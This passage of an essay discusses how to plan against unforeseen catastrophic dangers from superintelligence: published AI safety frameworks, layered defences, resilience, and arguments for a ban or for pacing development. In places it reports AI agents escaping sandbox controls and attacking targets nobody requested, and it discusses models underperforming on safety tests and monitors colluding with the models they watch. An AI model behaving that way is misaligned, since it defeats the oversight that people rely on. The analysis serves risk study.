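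However, such a sceptic need not worry much about the calculation if it counts only people alive today. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which would justify a very small budget. Ord and colleagues used the same method to set a limit for a larger probability. Assuming a world population of 6.5 billion, they calculated that a collider's risk of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million to keep the expected deaths below 1,000. Tiny probabilities start to determine decisions only when people add enormous numbers of future lives to the calculation. Whether to count those lives fully is an ethical dispute that applies to described dangers such as asteroids just as much as to unforeseen ones.

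Some people would rather ignore every probability below a fixed threshold. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such a man does not worry about it. But planners could get around such a threshold by dividing a risk into small parts. If 1,000 laboratories each ran a project with a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, every project would fall below Buffon's threshold, but together they would have about a 5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

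A planner can avoid this by estimating the total risk of a policy before applying any threshold, and by requiring evidence that the policy changes the risk. The stranger who promises an astronomical reward offers no such evidence, because refusing could just as easily earn it. People who want to stop building superintelligence because of unforeseen dangers have to offer some, and they can cite evidence about what machines can discover and how hard the discoveries would be to use. The weaker that evidence is, the less a planner should let the size of the imagined harm make up for it.

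## Planning from a list of threats and planning without one

A planner who accepts that unforeseen dangers deserve some effort must still decide what to do about them. AI companies and regulators mostly plan from lists. They name a few dangers, test each new model for them, and require stronger safeguards when a model does too well on the tests. Some also have procedures for finding dangers that are not yet on the list. The alternative is to choose measures that would help whatever the danger turned out to be, such as stocking food or limiting what an AI system can reach.

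### What the current frameworks name

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards each capability triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI also studies five others that it does not yet fully track, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform on safety tests.

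Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and systems that could sabotage the organisations using them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and systems that might undermine human control.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3%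 of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Code and a Californian law. It covers the same four risks as the Code. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The new one covers only "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, so it leaves out any danger that nobody could have foreseen.

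| Framework | Named risks | How an unnamed danger could get in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and five areas under study | Internal research, outside advice and periodic review |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The EU Code's four | A similar assessment, limited to foreseeable risks |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage | Published risk reports and revisions of the policy |
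| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Analysis of the main foreseeable routes to severe harm |
| EU Code | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Companies must compile a wider list and do some open-ended testing |

The lists are very similar, but this is weaker evidence that they are complete than it may seem, because the companies consult many of the same experts and read one another's rules. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. If the companies have all missed the same danger, comparing their lists will not reveal it.

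The EU Code has the most demanding procedure for finding unnamed risks. A company must use incident reports and information about similar models to consider possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which could be large enough to count. Some of its tests must also be open-ended, with testers looking for unexpected behaviour rather than measuring a capability chosen beforehand. These steps could find dangers that people have overlooked, but are unlikely to find one that the company's staff would fail to recognise when they saw it.

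### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI once made a more explicit commitment to keep looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and described this list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The company's Preparedness team was supposed to follow new research, watch how people misused OpenAI's models, and make the case for adding new categories. It was also supposed to send a monthly report to an advisory group, the company's leadership and the board.

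A sample scorecard in the same document has a row for each of the four tracked risks and another for "Unknown Unknowns", rated "Low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI made up all the ratings as examples, but it sketched tests that could justify the ratings for the four tracked risks and offered none for unknown unknowns. It is hard to see what such a test could have been, because a low rating for dangers nobody has thought of can only mean that the team looked and found nothing.

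The April 2025 version no longer mentions unknown unknowns, and OpenAI gives no reason for this in its twelve-point list of changes. It did explain other cuts, such as removing persuasion and giving less priority to safety drills. OpenAI now says that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. Before fully tracking one, it has to identify how the capability could cause severe harm and find a test that measures the capability. A danger that nobody has described cannot meet either condition. OpenAI can still study a capability that does not meet them, but only after somebody has identified it.

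OpenAI still reviews its categories when it learns something significant, and it kept a fast track for risks that develop quickly. Some of its thresholds also cover unforeseen dangers within a named field. A model reaches the highest biological threshold if, for instance, it can help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector".

OpenAI's list includes a category for self-improvement, partly because much faster AI research could produce new risks more quickly than the company could identify them. The list therefore covers the process most likely to generate unlisted dangers. Tracking that process is sensible, but people can learn from it only that they may be about to miss a danger.

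The main loss was that nobody had an explicit duty to search any more. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about the team that once had that duty. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The company was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, though it said this was not the only reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists three principles behind the new safeguards: monitoring what models do, aligning them so they are less likely to do harm, and limiting what they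 can access. All three could help with dangers that nobody has listed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Under such a rule, developers would have to justify a training run even if no critic had named a specific danger. But engineers usually build a safety case by listing hazards and dealing with each one, so the case can miss any hazard that the list misses. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability adds new complexity.

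OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026, so it is unclear whether the search for unknown unknowns will return.

### What lists do well

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model illustrates the advantages of lists. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards.

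Because OpenAI had written the threshold down beforehand, it had something definite to measure, and outsiders could ask whether the company was following its own rules. Nobody could have held it to a promise to be careful about unknown dangers in the same way. A list also makes the work easier to divide. Biologists can design the biological tests and security engineers the cyber tests, but there are no experts on dangers nobody has thought of. And a regulator can fine a company much more easily for skipping a required test than for failing to foresee a danger.

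A plan based on a list of dangers can be too weak even for the dangers on the list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one. However, it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Better drafting could fix this problem, but it couldn't add a danger that nobody has foreseen.

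People may leave a danger off a list because it is hard to measure or because they think someone else should deal with it. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in 2023 but removed it from its list in 2025, partly because it thought the problem needed society-wide solutions. In 2026 it included harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, though it describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. The danger was already known in 2025, so its absence from that year's list did not mean that nobody had thought of it.

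Present AI systems have mostly found things of familiar kinds, so lists of threats make sense for much of the work on these systems. The case for adding other measures gets stronger as systems become more likely to find something unfamiliar.

### Searching without a target

People can look for dangers without deciding in advance what those dangers are. *Clio* (2024), by Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to do this with conversations between people and AI models. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model labels each group so that analysts can see what people are doing. In one case, the pattern across conversations revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

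Such a search can find only what people or machines have already started to do, and only if analysts recognise that a group of conversations is harmful. It is therefore most useful for catching misuse before it has done much damage, and least useful against a danger whose first use would be catastrophic.

Car makers have a more systematic method. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that occur even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera might mistake a white lorry for bright sky. The standard sorts driving situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can make a known hazardous situation safer by redesigning the car or restricting where it may drive. To find the unknown hazardous ones, they run many varied tests on roads and in simulations. The unknown group shrinks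 with each one they find. They never show that it is empty, but stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The amount of testing can be enormous. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives

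3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Testers can save time by seeking out difficult situations instead of driving at random, but then they need to know which situations are difficult.

This approach works for cars partly because tests that go wrong are usually survivable and engineers can learn from them, and partly because tomorrow's roads mostly resemble those in the tests. Unlike a car, a capable AI system might behave well only because it is being tested, which is why OpenAI studies models' ability to underperform on evaluations. Testing in this style could find many hazards in weaker AI systems, but if a system could invent a catastrophic weapon, developers can't keep testing it until something goes wrong.

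### Starting from what must not fail

Another approach is to ask what people need to survive, without first asking what might harm them. Shahar Avin and colleagues developed a version of this in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). They describe a catastrophe by the critical system it would break, how it would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. Critical systems range from human cells and organs to ecosystems and the networks that supply food and power. Harm can spread through natural systems such as the atmosphere, through human networks such as trade, or by copying itself, as viruses do.

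Planning without a list of threats has an advantage because people know much more about what keeps them alive than about everything that could kill them. Whatever a superintelligence invented, it could kill most of humanity only by breaking something people need. An engineer can therefore look for weak points in a city's water supply without knowing who or what might exploit them.

A protection usually works against only some ways of breaking a system. Filters that remove bacteria from drinking water, for example, might let a poison through. The human body is also a critical system, and nobody can protect it against everything that could damage it. As with Dickens's attempt to classify every way humanity could end, broader categories cover more dangers but are less useful for deciding what to build.

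Food reserves are one of the clearer successes, because they help against several dangers that would have the same effect. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests. A country with enough stored food could feed its people through any of them, or through a harvest failure whose cause nobody has yet described. A planner who stored grain in 1980 would have been better prepared for nuclear winter without having heard of it.

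Present stocks would not last long. The world's stored cereals equal about 30% of what people and farm animals use in a year, so they would last

0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months

at the normal rate. People eat a little less than half of all cereals directly, so the stocks might last about eight months if nobody fed grain to animals or turned it into fuel. A nuclear winter could reduce harvests for years. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argue that storing several years of food would be very expensive. They suggest using a smaller reserve to gain time while people switch to food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood and bacteria that feed on natural gas.

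Refuges protect people by separating them from the danger. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations by how well they might survive an extreme pandemic and keep a technological society going, and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. An island that closed its borders in time would be safe from any disease that needed travellers to bring it, including a new one. New Zealand showed in 2020 that a country can do this, at least for a time and against a disease far milder than those Boyd and Wilson considered.

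Purpose-built shelters are less obviously worthwhile. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead found few scenarios in which they would make the difference between survival and extinction. In many disasters, some people would survive anyway because they live in remote places or are aboard submarines. In the worst disasters, a shelter might not help. A hostile superintelligence would be one of the worst, since it could look for the shelters and wait for the people inside to come out.

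### Three layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg combine several kinds of protection in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). The first layer is prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting. The second is response, which stops it from becoming global. The third is resilience, which allows some people to survive and recover from a global catastrophe. The chance of extinction is then

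P(start) × P(global, given a start) × P(extinction, given a global catastrophe).

Halving any of these three figures halves the total, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easiest to halve. When nobody knows what the danger is, this favours response and resilience, because prevention often depends on knowing what to prevent. A response can start at the first signs of harm, before anyone understands the cause. Resilience depends least on the cause, although it still matters whether the disaster spoils the food or the air.

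Some preparations would speed up responses to many different dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools that help groups make decisions, and removing rules that would stop governments from using advanced AI when they need it. It also recommends that people learn about the likely challenges beforehand so they can catch up more quickly at crucial moments. None of this requires knowing what the danger will be, and it could help people notice sooner what is wrong with an invention.

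Suppose each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, which means that the failure of one layer doesn't make the others any likelier to fail, all three fail with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. This result is attractive because three mediocre protections seem to make one excellent protection. But the formula for extinction asks how likely each layer is to fail once the earlier ones have failed. Tests of each layer separately do not answer that question.

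For instance, suppose that on one occasion in twenty a single weakness disables all three layers. On the other nineteen, each layer fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which brings its total failure rate to one in ten, just as before. The chance that all three fail is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05,

or one in twenty. This is fifty times higher than in the first calculation, although each layer would perform exactly as well in its own tests.

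Accidents and natural disasters can cause this kind of shared failure too. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Engineers can look for these shared weaknesses and reduce them, for example by putting some generators on higher ground, and a tsunami won't change in response the way an intelligent adversary might.

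### An opponent that looks for the gap

A capable opponent might find a weakness that all three layers share, and it would then use that weakness every time, even if each layer fails on average only one time in twenty. That average becomes irrelevant because it describes conditions the opponent did not choose. A superintelligence that is good at finding options people have overlooked is also likely to be good at finding gaps that the designers of all three layers overlooked.

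OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a layered defence for AI models. During research, developers run models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. They test alignment and monitor models closely when employees use them, and add protections against misuse when the public does. The layers do different jobs, but a model good enough at attacking computers might get through several of them. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents could escape controls meant to isolate them. An AI monitor that resembles the model it watches may also miss the same tricks that model would miss, or even cooperate with it.

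An opponent can defeat even independent layers if it can keep trying. If there are three layers and it has a one in ten chance of passing each, it would need about 1,000 attempts on average to pass all three in a single attempt. But a hacker who gets into the first computer can often stay there while working on the next. An opponent that keeps its place needs an average of about ten attempts per layer, or thirty in total.

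Detection can restore much of the protection. Suppose the defenders catch half of all failed attempts, and that catching one lets them stop the opponent for good. On each attempt, the opponent has a 10% chance of passing the layer and a 45% chance of getting caught. Otherwise it tries again. Its chance of passing the layer before anyone catches it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 0.18,

and its chance of passing all three is about 0.18³, or 0.6%. Without detection, it would eventually succeed. An alarm on existing barriers may therefore be worth more than an additional barrier. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI designed its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, which helps only if stopping the model half an hour later is still possible. The calculation also assumes that defenders can recognise an attempt when they see one. An opponent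 with an unfamiliar method might get through without doing anything that looked suspicious.

The same layers can work much better when nobody is searching for a gap. A laboratory worker who accidentally releases a dangerous organism doesn't time the accident for a day when the ventilation, the alarm and the hospital have all failed. Engineers still have to watch for causes that could disable several layers at once, such as a power cut, but there are only so many of these, and people can learn from each failure.

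Human misuse falls between the two. A terrorist does look for weaknesses, but usually has limited skill, money and time, and risks arrest with each attempt. Someone who gets past one layer of defense, by tricking an AI model into giving instructions, may not get past the next, which could require buying screened DNA or working safely with a pathogen. But a person with an obedient superintelligence would have much of its ability to search for weaknesses. The model's own refusal is then an especially important layer, because the others may face an opponent as capable as the model itself.

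### Limiting what a system can reach and do

Developers can also limit the system instead of preparing for what it might invent. A model with no internet connection, no passwords and no memory between tasks has fewer ways to act on anything it discovers, so these limits offer some protection even against dangers nobody has foreseen.

But a useful system has to produce output, and people can carry it into the world. A sealed machine that designs a medicine could make a mistake in the design, or hide a second function in it that no reviewer recognises. Limits on access therefore work best against a machine that acts by itself. They do less to prevent accidents, and they don't stop an authorised user who wants a weapon.

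On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want these limits because they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

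Unlike most other measures, limiting a machine's abilities would directly address the possibility that people cannot recognise a dangerous plan. If its abilities stayed close enough to people's own, reviewers would have a better chance of following what it proposed. The weaker problem would remain, because a machine only slightly better than people could still find something they had missed, and one that merely thought much faster could produce more plans than anybody had time to review.

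Enforcing such a limit also requires a measure of how capable a system is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity usually falls as models become more capable, and researchers can calculate it without naming a danger.

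Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts words, is at best a rough guide to its abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much better at inventing things while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which is closer to what matters than how well it predicts words.

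### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would make resilience the main approach to its catastrophic risks. They mean preparing society in advance to limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong. They argue that policymakers disagree too much about the future of AI to rely on a single forecast, and should prefer policies that would help in many futures. Their recommendations include stronger protection for computers and public health, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and institutions such as a free press that help a society notice and correct its mistakes.

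They also doubt that developers can put most of the protection inside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user wants to sell something or steal a password. Email filters and web browsers can block the fraud later, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Similarly, an organisation with good backups can restore its files whether the attacker used a known flaw or one nobody had seen before.

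OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes similar recommendations for computer security. It says that defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available, which gives them an advantage that may be brief. It calls for governments to require better security and support defenders, and it says that recovery and maintenance have been underfunded for decades. These measures would probably be worth paying for even if no superintelligence ever existed, which makes them easier to justify than a shelter that might never be used.

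Resilience can conflict with limits on access. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few organisations. They think it would be hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and that it would make society more fragile. If everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone, and fewer people would have the tools or experience to respond. But spreading powerful models widely gives more people a chance to misuse them. The effect on society's safety depends on whether defenders can repair weaknesses faster than attackers find them.

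Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is persuasive for most dangers. People have usually made new technologies safer by surviving the early accidents and learning from them, and resilience makes that easier. But this approach works only if enough people and institutions survive the first disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor can assume that more readily than most because they expect AI's effects to arrive gradually and doubt that any system will gain overwhelming power. Someone who expects a superintelligence to invent a weapon that kills everyone at once can accept nearly all of their recommendations and still think the recommendations deal mainly with lesser disasters.

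## Whether the argument supports slowing or stopping development

A country with stored food and well-protected computers could survive many disasters that nobody predicted, but perhaps not a weapon that a superintelligence designed to get around those preparations. Some people conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Others would build towards one in small steps and examine each step, and some think delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. All of them can accept that lists of dangers are incomplete, but they disagree, mainly about what people would do with extra time and who would keep building in the meantime.

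### From "we cannot prepare" to "do not build it"

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have its own goals and to pursue them with strategies that no human can anticipate. If nobody can plan a defence against those strategies, the safest course is not to build a superintelligence. Kraus reports that they therefore propose an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and governments would shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. They would not wait for clearer signs of danger. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not expect a warning big enough to make action easy.

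The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is milder. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can develop it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Tens of thousands of people signed it. According to the institute, they include eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

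The Statement itself does not mention undiscovered dangers, and its supporters argue mostly from loss of control. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI writes that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AIs vastly smarter than people. Undiscovered dangers give supporters an additional reason, because even a machine that people could control might supply its users with new weapons. But that reason leads to a ban only with three further premises:

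- No preparation available today would bring the risk from those dangers down to an acceptable level.
- Governments can stop everybody who might build a superintelligence.
- People would be in a better position after waiting than they are now.

It is hard to believe both that preparation would fail and that waiting would help. If people can never prepare for a danger nobody has described, waiting achieves nothing and the ban has to be permanent. Supporters of waiting can reasonably answer that researchers might learn to give machines the goals they intend, and that governments might use the time to store food and secure laboratories. But people would still be hardly any closer to listing the inventions that only a superintelligence could find. Scientists might one day agree that a machine will do what its developers want, but it is less clear how they could agree that nothing it discovers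 will be dangerous. They would have to settle for agreeing that the total risk is low.

A permanent ban avoids this difficulty, but people would give up whatever a superintelligence could have done for them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their bill would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause other advanced development until the United States has comprehensive rules.

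### Whether a halt would hold

AI companies train their most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make, so inspectors could look for those chips. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring.

Such a limit would get harder to enforce as training methods improved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold every year, MacAskill and Moorhouse report. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need

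100,000 / 3⁵ ≈ 410

in five years, and about two in ten years. This is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the research as well as count the chips. But an inspector can find a data centre much more easily than an idea for a better training method.

A halt need not be perfect to be worthwhile. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that building a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A successful ten-year halt would cut this to 5%, but would add a 1% risk of some other catastrophe that the machine would have prevented, for a total of about 6%. If the halt fails, somebody builds the machine in secret with less care, at a risk of 15%. With f as the chance that the halt fails, the risk under a halt is

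6% × (1 − f) + 15% × f,

which is below 10% as long as f is below about 44%. If waiting would cut the original risk only to 8%, however, the halt is worthwhile only when f is below about 17%. So the less people would gain from the time, the more reliable the enforcement has to be.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities: developing AI safely, judging how risky a development is, and holding back when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Undiscovered dangers mainly make risk harder to judge. Governments could make up for poor judgment by holding back, but they would need good judgment to decide when to stop holding back.

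### The case for pacing

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

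The open letter from frontier lab employees asked only for the means to slow down, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. CNN's report, Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented it as a call to slow down. Because the request was limited, people who disagreed about slowing down could sign it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

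Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

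Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He does not want companies to stop training models.

Amodei also thinks extra time has become valuable since 2023, when people called for a pause. The models then, he says, were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

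This supports the premise that waiting would help, but it arguably supports a longer wait than he wants. If present models are, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight", researchers could also study them during a halt. Pacing, unlike a halt, would let them check whether the lessons from one model still hold for the next.

### What developers and governments have done since

Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace development and promised OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but said research itself was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects people from its users, but does less to protect them from a danger the model discovers while in use inside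 the company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for American legislation and describes what Anthropic had already done on its own. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

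Other evidence suggests development has barely slowed. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says outside evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill the company has supported would have done none of what Amodei describes.

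President Trump refused to slow AI down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has accepted some cooperation, including a channel through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other and a voluntary accord that recommends steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. Neither requires anyone to slow development. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and commit the government to seeking an international ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes the bill as the first of its kind.

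### What small steps can reveal

Pacing makes people safer from an unforeseen danger if the danger first appears in a form that they can notice and survive. Suppose researchers could measure capability on a single scale. A danger becomes visible in a mild form at level 80 and could kill everyone at level 100. If each new model is 10 levels above the last, at least one will fall between 80 and 100 and give a warning. If each is 40 levels above the last, and nobody knows where the sequence starts, the chance that one falls in that range is

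20 / 40 = 0.5.

Developing AI in smaller steps improves the odds of seeing a danger while it is still mild, until the steps are as small as the range of capability in which the danger is mild. But some dangers may have no mild form, and no step would be small enough to reveal those early.

A small step can also differ in kind from earlier ones. The United States expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, less than the roughly 10 megatons of a hydrogen bomb it had tested in 1952, but Castle Bravo exploded with more than twice the expected force. The 1952 test gave no warning of this because its fuel was liquid deuterium, whereas Castle Bravo used a solid fuel containing lithium. Similarly, an AI model might score only slightly better than its predecessor on every test and still be the first that can work in a field nobody had thought to test.

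Yudkowsky and Soares think the step-by-step approach will fail with AI at the most important point, because developers can safely test only an AI too weak to kill everyone and will eventually have to trust what they learned from it when they build one that could. Kraus replies that they do not explain why the break between weak and strong AI should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, methods that worked on one model should mostly work on the next. The chimpanzee comparison, in which a brain several times larger made an enormous difference, shows that sharp breaks can happen, but not that one will happen with AI.

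The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that dangers from AI will come with gradual warnings. The agents did little lasting damage, and within weeks developers were treating the incident as a preview of something worse. But people had already described AI systems that escape and attack computers, so the incident doesn't show that a new kind of weapon would also come with a warning.

Waiting periods limit how often a new model can help build another, but not how much better the next one is. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four successive rounds a year, compared with about 26 for a 14-day wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even the longer periods would let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Amodei also wants companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance further. Those would help more with large jumps between models, but nobody knows what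 to measure.

According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably determine a model's potential future dangers, so official approval might only make careless development look safe. This objection is serious for dangers that nobody has described, because examiners cannot test for them directly. Examiners can still watch for unexpected behaviour, but three months may not be long enough. Specialists took fourteen years to act on a journalist's question about mirror bacteria. A team with the right expertise and a duty to look would surely have been faster, though nobody knows by how much.

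### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

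In the simplest version of his model, people either launch a superintelligence or never do, and the better choice is the one that gives people alive today more years on average. If they would otherwise live another 40 years, and success would give them 1,400, launching is better as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

After accounting for complications, including the quality of the extra years and the possibility that each one matters less than the last, Bostrom finds that high risks are still often worth accepting, though he does not recommend a 97% risk.

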